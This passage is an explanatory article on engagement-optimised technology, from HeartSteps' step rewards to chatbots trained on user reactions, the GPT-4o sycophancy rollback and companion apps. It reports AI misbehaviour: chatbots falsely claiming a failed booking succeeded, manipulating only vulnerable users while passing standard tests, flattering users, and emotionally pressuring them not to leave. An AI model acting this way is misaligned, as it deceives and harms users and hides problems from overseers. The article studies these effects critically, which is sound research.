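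In the same survey, people reported spending less time watching television, films and YouTube or reading the news on any device, which suggests that they did not simply switch to another screen. By contrast, people who left Facebook for the 2018 trial watched more television alone. Television was available in both studies, so the difference may come from how motivated the phone-block participants were, or from losing the whole internet on their phones instead of one website. The phone-block participants' average reported sleep rose by about 17 minutes a night, from 7.10 to 7.39 hours. The Danish children in Pedersen's study slept no differently, but they were much younger and researchers measured their sleep with electrodes.

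More exercise may have had little to do with the improvement in well-being. In the researchers' statistical model, the whole "offline world" score accounts for about 17% of the improvement, while feelings of self-control account for about 40%. Such models can't establish cause, since someone who feels happier may go out more. In a separate two-week experiment, *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone*, cutting phone use by an hour a day improved mental health and reduced problematic phone use more than adding half an hour of exercise did. Spending less time on a phone can apparently help people even if they don't become fitter.

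Surveys of students make the connection with exercise look much stronger. *One-year update on physical activity and smartphone addiction in university students*, a 2025 review of 16 studies, reports that students who scored higher for smartphone addiction were less active, by about 0.62 standard deviations on average. But 14 of the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show which came first. A student who breaks her ankle will probably move less and use her phone more, and a depressed student may do the same. The only randomised trial in the review had 90 participants.

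### An app that learns from steps

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, uses a learning algorithm that is rewarded for users' movement instead of their time on a screen. Up to five times a day, the app decides whether to send a suggestion that suits the user's surroundings. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm in the app's second version, which is for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps a person takes in the 30 minutes after each decision, so going from 100 steps to 200 counts for as much as from 1,000 to 2,000.

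The first version did not learn. At each of the five times, it had a 30% chance of sending a walking suggestion, a 30% chance of sending one to break up sitting, and a 40% chance of sending nothing, according to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024). This design, a micro-randomised trial, lets researchers compare the half-hours after a prompt with the half-hours after none, many times for each person.

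Forty-four adults took part for six weeks. On average, a walking suggestion increased steps in the next half-hour by 59, or 24%. At one and a half such suggestions a day, that is fewer than 90 extra steps, or about a minute of walking. At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, so the effect in the later weeks must have been far smaller. The average gain for both kinds of suggestion together was 14%, which was not quite statistically significant.

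HeartSteps' suggestions to break up sitting, which encourage people to stand up, stretch or move around, had no detectable effect on steps. But someone can follow a suggestion by getting up and stretching for five minutes, and a step counter registers almost none of that, so the null result doesn't show that people stayed seated.

Fading is a problem for any algorithm that learns only from the next half-hour. Each prompt may bring a few extra steps now, while making the user more likely to ignore later ones. Liao and colleagues therefore made the algorithm keep a running total of recent prompts, which they call the dosage, x:

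xₜ₊₁ = 0.95xₜ + (1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision, otherwise 0)

With five decisions a day, a prompt loses half its weight in a little under three days. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much another prompt would reduce future activity. It then draws a guess at the immediate benefit from a range of plausible values and sends the prompt only if the guess exceeds the estimated reduction.

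Suppose the algorithm estimates that a prompt will raise steps by about 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If it sets the penalty for prompting at zero, it will send the prompt about 84% of the time. After a week of frequent prompts, it might set the penalty at 15% and send the next one only about 31% of the time. Choosing at random also helps the algorithm learn, because it keeps testing prompts with uncertain effects. A feed that maximised tonight's viewing would not need such a penalty unless its designers also counted the days when an annoyed user stayed away.

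Messages to break up sitting run on a separate schedule, which aims for an average of 1.5 a day to avoid burdening users. Meng and colleagues analysed data from 82 people in the second and third HeartSteps trials and found that the scheduler met its targets on average, though not for every participant. They tested when the app sent its messages, so their results don't show whether anyone sat less.

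*A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares hourly step counts across HeartSteps trials. Participants in Seattle walked most around midday, while a later group of 79 overweight adults in Southern California walked most in the morning and late afternoon, perhaps because many had begun to work partly from home. An algorithm that starts with expectations based on one group could send its first prompts to the next group at the wrong times. Xu and colleagues built simulated participants so that designers can compare algorithms before trying them on real people.

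Designers also have to decide how soon after a prompt a walk must happen to count. *Text messages to promote physical activity in patients*, by Resnicow, Murphy and colleagues, describes the VALENTINE trial, which measured heart patients' steps for 60 minutes after smartwatch messages, twice as long as HeartSteps did. Even an hour may be too short. In another trial, researchers detected no increase in steps over the four hours after a walking prompt, and participants said they had treated the messages as reminders for the whole day. If a woman reads a prompt at noon and takes a long walk after dinner, an algorithm that counts only the steps in the next 30 minutes will treat the noon prompt as ineffective.

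### Why opening a health app says little about health

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists three possible rewards for HeartSteps, a health app: steps, how people feel about physical activity, and engagement with the app. If the designers chose engagement, the algorithm would learn to send whatever people tap on. A woman who has got into the habit of walking to work may no longer need the app, but the algorithm would treat her lack of engagement as a failure. It would treat an anxious man as a success if he checked his step count ten times a day, even if he walked no further than before.

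*Effects of Using a Smartphone App Combined With Behavior Change Techniques* notes that use of activity apps tends to fall over time. The decline alone doesn't show whether people got bored or no longer needed help. It also limits what researchers can learn from those who remain. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* used data from ten people in a year-long HeartSteps trial, selected partly because less than 40% of their data on key measures was missing. Their records can be used to model how app use and walking relate from day to day, but they reveal little about people who stopped using the tracker early.

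Meeting step goals more often does not necessarily mean walking more, though it may seem a better sign of health than opening an app. Companies have a good reason to adjust goals to the user, since *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that fixed targets discourage some people. But in a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, a private health insurer's customers got personalised step goals and a bonus. They met their weekly goals more often, but the researchers could not detect an increase in their average weekly steps over six weeks.

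This can happen simply because a goal is easier to meet. Someone who walks 7,000 steps a day will always miss a goal of 10,000 and always meet one of 6,500, without changing her behaviour. The registry entry doesn't establish that this was the reason, and a small increase in steps may have gone undetected. But an insurer that judged the programme by goals met would have called it a success whether or not people walked more.

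Step counts are closer to health than taps or goals, but they are still a proxy. A wrist tracker can miss most of a bicycle ride, and Liao and colleagues warn that it may record stray hand movements as steps. If a man with a bad knee walks further after every prompt, the algorithm will keep prompting him, because its reward doesn't account for harm to his knee.

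## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

HeartSteps can learn from steps because a tracker counts them. A chatbot's developers have no comparable record of whether its advice worked. If a woman asks how to make up with her sister, the developers can see the chatbot's answer and whether she tapped a thumbs-up, but not whether the sisters are speaking a month later. For questions like hers, they rely heavily on users' reactions.

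Some of the people who judge a chatbot's answers are paid raters, who compare two answers to the same question using the company's guidelines. Others are users, who can tap a thumb or a heart under an answer while they chat. A company can also track retention, the share of users who come back after a given number of days.

With raters' comparisons, developers train a reward model that gives each answer a score, r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is:

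P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model scores answer A one point higher than answer B, raters should choose A about 73% of the time. This percentage depends only on the difference between the scores. The chatbot then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Users' reactions are harder to learn from than raters' comparisons, because a user normally sees only one answer. The reward model has to predict whether an answer will get a thumbs-up by comparing it with answers to other people's questions. A thumbs-up may also reflect earlier answers in the conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, tested how much seeing only one answer matters by taking a public set of raters' comparisons and discarding one answer from each pair.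 The reward model became only 3% less accurate at picking the answer that raters preferred. But the labels still came from people who had seen both answers, so the test probably makes users' reactions look more informative than they are.

Han and colleagues still argue for training chatbots on users' reactions, because raters follow the researchers' idea of a good answer and users may want something else. A rater also can't say whether advice about a quarrel with a sister suits the user's situation. However, raters have the advantage of not being the target of a chatbot's flattery.

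### Rewarding longer chats

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company behind it made an early attempt to train on users' behaviour alone, described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023). It used its logs to label answers as engaging or not. One reward model learned to predict whether the user would keep chatting after an answer, and another predicted whether the user would press a button to get a different answer. The chatbot wrote four candidates for each answer, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

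In a 30-day A/B test on new users, the researchers compared chatbot versions using three different reward models with a version that had none. They reported conversations up to 70% longer and an increase in retention of more than 30%. They didn't train on retention because they would have had to wait weeks for each result.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
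|---|---|---|
| User keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Using predictions of whether people would keep chatting lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Perhaps some answers prolong a conversation by leaving something unresolved, while answers that users accept at the first attempt give them a reason to come back. Whatever the reason, conversation length was a poor guide even to retention, the company's own commercial goal.

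Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the answers they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings made no clear difference to conversation length.

Irvine and colleagues treat entertainment as the purpose of a chatbot app and assume that people talk longer and return more often when they find the chatbot captivating. They did not measure whether users felt less lonely, became dependent on the app or were better off after a month.

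### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues trained on a more deliberate signal. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, and they do this for about one answer in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of answers with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and stayed longer.

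The reward model predicted hearts well. When Meta tested ten earlier versions of the chatbot on real users, the reward model's average score for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But the developers hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the correlation could still break down once they did, as happened with the video-maker and watch time.

Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. All three also had separate rewards for helpfulness, as judged by paid raters, and for safety.

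| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Average helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 to about 128 hearts per 100,000 answers. The 9.7% increase could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every answer as independent, although one user can give many hearts.

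Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the formula above, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points implies that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The loss is modest for a typical answer, but it affects far more answers than the extra hearts do. On questions designed to provoke unsafe answers, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both new versions.

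The chatbot became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and started saying goodbye. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The moderate version answered one greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day, and the aggressive version answered one user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

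A reward for continued chatting, like Chai's, would discourage these goodbyes because they tend to end the conversation. The two signals therefore train a chatbot to behave in opposite ways when a user might be finished, and neither measures whether the user got what she came for.

The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness. This would probably stop the stray goodbyes, which raters can easily recognise as unhelpful. It would do less to prevent errors that raters, like users, don't notice. The reward model for hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where there is often no fact to check.

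### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly because the company had relied too much on users' reactions. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version.

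Users complained that the chatbot had become fawning. The company described the behaviour as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. The new version endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It might, for example, have encouraged a man who was furious with his boss to resign that afternoon.

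OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this post "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), which explained how the company trains and tests its updates.

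According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

When a chatbot's reward combines users' ratings with a primary signal, a company can change which answer training favours by changing the weight on the ratings, without making either signal any worse. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 6 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the ratings count half as much as the primary signal, the honest answer wins by 11 to 10.5. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 14.

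OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that users' ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It didn't publish an experiment that retrained the model without the new signal. The update is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up ratings than Meta's comparison of three versions is about the effect of hearts.

Before OpenAI launched a ChatGPT update that proved sycophantic, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said that it felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

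The A/B test was a poor check because it used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the chatbot. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its advice has improved.

The testers' part in the decision is less clear. An outside account, *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, reports that testers had instructions to focus on tone and style, but none that explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI says some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, which could mean they noticed the sycophancy but did not identify it as such.

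Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. These changes make it easier to act on a tester's doubts, but someone still has to decide when a doubt is serious enough to block a model that thousands of users liked.

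### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Average ratings can also hide harm to a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, because an experiment on real people could have hurt them. The researchers started with a chatbot that its developers had already trained to behave safely. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's answers, and the researchers then trained the chatbot to get better ratings.

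In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip wasn't a good idea. Even a careful user's rating can mislead, because she gives it before she gets to the airport and finds out whether she has a ticket.

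In another experiment, the simulated users talked about personal problems, and some of them gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged harmful plans. When the researchers reduced these users to 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or dependent on it, and encouraged only their harmful plans. It continued to give the other users sensible advice.

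Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of the chatbot's answers both before and after such training, while approval in the 2% group rises from 20% to 90%. Overall approval rises from 69% to 70.4%, so a company would see a small improvement. A tester who then reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none from the 2% group. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

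Adding safety training helped only a little. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

These experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. The researchers wrote the cues into the users' backgrounds, while real people give less obvious signs of being easily led. The researchers also acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent real users in every setting. But a chatbot that remembers months of conversations can pick up more of these signs than one that sees a single message, and OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

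### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy also affects people who aren't especially vulnerable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by comparing how often 11 language models and humans approved of what users said they had done. On average, the models approved 49% more often. The human answers came from professional columnists and popular Reddit replies, not from friends, who may flatter too.

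The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One person had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The Decoder reports that the most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

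Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to find out how such answers affect people. In two of them, people imagined they had written a post whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

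People who got the approving answers felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined cases and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. In the live chats, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone of the answers (warm or neutral) nor their stated source (human or AI) affected these results.

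Yet people liked the approving version more. In the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants in the live chats and one of the experiments with imagined conflicts rated the approving answers 9% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot 6 to 9% more. Their stated likelihood of using it again for similar questions was 13% higher. They were about equally likely to describe the approving and disapproving versions as objective or fair, so they apparently did not recognise the flattery.

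The live chats compare approval with disapproval, and neither version of the chatbot was designed to be balanced. Part of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. The preference for the approving version is also less surprising than if the alternative had been a tactful adviser who could see both sides. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, which the researchers deliberately kept ambiguous, so some people may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined cases don't have that problem, but participants had no real relationship at stake in them.

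All three experiments measured intentions straight after the conversation, and someone who feels vindicated then may still call her friend the next day. Even so, the results are strong evidence that people can rate advice more highly even when it makes them less inclined to consider the other side. In the preprint's analysis, the approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person.

### Why a careful rating still records the moment

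One argument for training on ratings is that they are more deliberate than clicks. A user has to decide to give a thumbs-up, but can watch a video to the end without deciding to. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted produced a feed with less anger. If engagement misleads because it records impulses, training on considered judgements should help.

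Reflection probably does help with impulses. But participants in the live chats wrote down their impressions of the chatbot before rating it, which is more thought than most users give to a thumbs-up, and they still preferred the version that took their side. More reflection couldn't have told them that Cheng and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to approve of whatever they had done, or what would happen if they followed its advice. The researchers suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy, but participants learned which version they had used only after giving their ratings.

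In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, call this wider problem alignment myopia, in which developers focus on what users prefer in the moment and pay too little attention to what happens to them later. They argue that raters' comparisons have the same limit as users' ratings, because raters and users both judge individual answers as they appear. A student may reasonably rate a complete solution to her homework higher than a hint because it saves her an hour. But a rating she gives in March can't reflect whether she will be able to solve a similar problem in the June exam.

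The paper is a review and argument without new experiments, and its evidence is uneven. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early gains in productivity came with a gradual loss of expertise, but many of the other harms they list are possibilities researchers have raised. They also describe lasting benefits, such as the confidence people gain from rehearsing a difficult conversation. The case for myopia therefore rests more on the fact that current training would hardly detect long-term harm than on proof that chatbots cause it.

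Denton and colleagues think retention doesn't solve the problem, even though it covers a longer period than a thumbs-up. They point out that operators of recommender systems moved from clicks to long-term retention years ago, and that people can keep returning to something that makes their lives worse. A student who has stopped learning to solve problems herself, for example, has more reason to return to the chatbot.

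The alternative is to measure how people fare over months, but this is slow and expensive, and the results are hard to connect to a particular model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so a user in a six-month study would have talked to three or four versions. If her confidence had fallen by the end, the researchers would have to work out which version was responsible, or whether something else in her life, such as a new job, was the cause.

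Even with good measurements, a company would have to decide how much of a user's present satisfaction to give up for her later benefit. The student may just want her homework done, and a chatbot that gives only hints overrides that preference. Denton and colleagues accept that this raises a problem of paternalism, made harder because people and cultures disagree about what a good life is. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising for and over what period. A partial answer is to ask the student in advance whether she wants solutions or hints, as Allcott and colleagues let people set limits on their apps, though she may not be able to predict what help she will need later in the year.

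Companies' stated aims fall well short of this. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Its second account lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like them. Han and colleagues at Meta say they would like to optimise for retention, engagement and trust next.

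OpenAI doesn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Asking users every few months would be a real improvement on a thumbs-up because it could catch advice they came to regret, but it would still miss harm that users don't notice or that falls on someone else. For example, a woman may be entirely satisfied with a chatbot that has taken her side against her sister for two years.

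## Companion chatbots, time spent and loneliness

Companion chatbots play friends, partners or fictional characters, and people use them mainly for the conversation itself. A company therefore has more reason to count a long session as a success with a companion chatbot than with an ordinary assistant, where it may just mean that the task was difficult.

Suppose four people each talk to the same companion chatbot for 90 minutes a night. Ana is writing a detective story with it and loves doing so. Ben's wife died in the spring, and he talks to it at two in the morning, when nobody else he knows is awake. Carla opens the app in bed out of habit and is often bored by it. Dev tries to leave after 20 minutes, but the chatbot tells him something new whenever he says goodnight.

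The company's log shows 90 minutes each for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev. In the model of a user who stays longer than she wants, Ana has a long span (q), Ben has a poor outside option (W), and Carla and Dev have trouble leaving (p). Loneliness makes the log even harder to interpret, because it can be both a reason for using a companion and a result of it.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive. They also randomly assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, a personal question each day (such as what they were most grateful for), or an impersonal one (such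 as how historical events shaped modern technology).

The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being apart from it), and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

The type of chatbot people were randomly assigned had its clearest effect on how long they used it. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. A designer can apparently get people to use a chatbot about 40% longer by switching from text to an engaging voice, even if they are no lonelier to begin with.

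The effects on loneliness are less clear. After adjusting for time spent chatting, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. Those given personal questions were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could talk about anything. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Adjusting for time also weakens the benefit of randomising, because the version of the chatbot affected how long people chatted. For example, someone who types to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may be keener on chatbots than someone who spends ten minutes with an engaging voice.

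People who chose to chat for longer finished the month lonelier, spent less time with others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign how long people chatted. They adjusted for people's scores at the start, but that can't account for what happened later. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he will probably feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on his loneliness.

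Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since there was no comparison group without a chatbot. Most participants had never tried a companion app, and even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who spends 90 minutes a night with a companion chatbot.

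### What Character.AI users reported

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users have created, including romantic partners, mentors and therapists. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used it, 237 of whom donated chat histories totaling 464,687 messages. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

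The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. They identified companionship in three ways.

| Evidence of companionship | How common it was | Link with well-being (regression coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as their main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 |
| Described the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 |
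| Had companionship conversations in their donated chats | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 |

Few users said they came for companionship, but far more described or had conversations that resembled companionship. Some of these conversations were scenes in a story, so the transcripts don't prove that users who didn't say they came for companionship were hiding their motives or unaware of them.

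By all three measures, companionship use was associated with lower well-being. But in the survey data, people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher well-being. The intensity scale, adapted from one for Facebook, covers pride in using chatbots and their place in daily routines as well as frequency of use, so a high score partly reflects enthusiasm. Among the smaller group who donated chats, intensity had no clear link with well-being.

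Zhang and colleagues also report that the negative link between companionship and well-being was stronger among intensive users. For people who came mainly for something else, each step up in intensity went with a rise of 0.30 in well-being. For people who came mainly for companionship, the change was about zero (0.30 − 0.31). The gap therefore widened because the other users reported higher well-being as intensity rose, while those seeking companionship reported about the same.

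Among people who used the chatbot mainly for companionship, those more willing to confide in it reported lower well-being (coefficient about −0.30). Neither this pattern nor the earlier one was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users from people's descriptions instead of their stated main reason for using the chatbot. People also tend to confide more when something is wrong, and many of the most revealing chats were about distress, including suicidal thoughts.

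People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and to confide in them. They also reported much lower well-being, and companionship use did not measurably narrow or widen that gap. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers work, said that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being. This seems inconsistent with the preprint, whose regression implies that intensive use was associated with higher well-being among people with small networks, and more strongly than among people with large ones.

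Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they could not observe anyone becoming lonelier. PhillyVoice's headline, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), went further than this evidence. The researchers offer two explanations for their results: people may get used to turning to chatbots instead of other people, or people who already feel bad may seek out chatbots.

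### A year later

Much of the same team surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later, when 439 responded. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant direct link between use at the start and later well-being. It does report an indirect link, in that people who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being.

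Time with other people accounted for part of the link between continued use and well-being. In the second survey, heavier users spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of only about −0.02. The rest of the link was about −0.06, which is three times as large, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The abstract's claim that less time with others mainly explains the results is therefore too strong.

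The researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, along with well-being, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who became depressed that year might have seen fewer friends and talked to a chatbot more. About 63% of the original sample did not take the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment site. Those who did take it tended to have started with lower well-being and less intensive use. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but they don't know what happened to the people who left.

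Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes another year-long study of adults in four English-speaking countries. It suggests that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that using them may deepen loneliness. Following people over time provides better evidence than a single survey, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could still increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

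### When the user says goodbye

Dev's problem is easier to test because some people say goodbye to a companion before they leave, which is useful evidence that they want to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for farewells in three sets of chats and found them in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, with a higher share in longer conversations.

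The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps to see how each would respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the reply. On five of the apps, the share of replies that used emotional pressure to keep the user there averaged 37.4%, with a low of 13.5% on Chai and a high of 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

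Chai's relatively low rate is surprising, since the company had trained its chatbots to prolong conversations. The audit can't show whether any company intended these replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some replies may simply fit the character. A jealous vampire, for example, may beg people to stay because such characters do so in fiction.

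The researchers then tested the effects on 1,161 adults, who each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. Each person got one of six replies to the farewell and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read an exchange on a fictional app that included one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

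| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
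| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting for longer. The increase in engagement of up to 14 times in the paper's abstract refers to the number of messages, which started close to zero. Time spent chatting rose at most about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

Enjoyment did not explain the increase. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, people stayed largely out of curiosity. Anger led people to send more messages, but not to stay significantly longer, probably because they wrote back briefly to object. Guilt didn't explain any of the effects, even though some replies seem designed to cause it. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this, since participants had only just met the chatbot. Guilt may work differently on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

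The researchers also read 250 conversations in which users had answered a manipulative reply from the chatbot. In about three-quarters of them, the user said again that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and their messages would be counted as engagement in a log of messages. One user, whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed", offered to talk again after eight that evening.

People who read the begging or arm-grabbing replies were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and would criticise it to others. The promise of one more thing had no detectable effect on either intention, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tested these replies for time spent and cancellations would probably drop the begging and keep the promise of one more thing. The evidence on cancellations is weak, though, because people were only imagining what they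 would do with a fictional app.

Pressure to stay can continue after the conversation ends. The University of British Columbia article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that Character.AI warns people who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared". It also describes a 2026 study of 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or feared they were. The researchers found three main patterns: fantasy and role play, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Some people reported that they couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, or that they deleted the app and then downloaded it again.

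These posts help show what compulsive use can be like, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers chose posts about addiction, so the sample leaves out people who use chatbots happily or never write about them. AI addiction is also not a clinical diagnosis.

### Comfort that fades by morning

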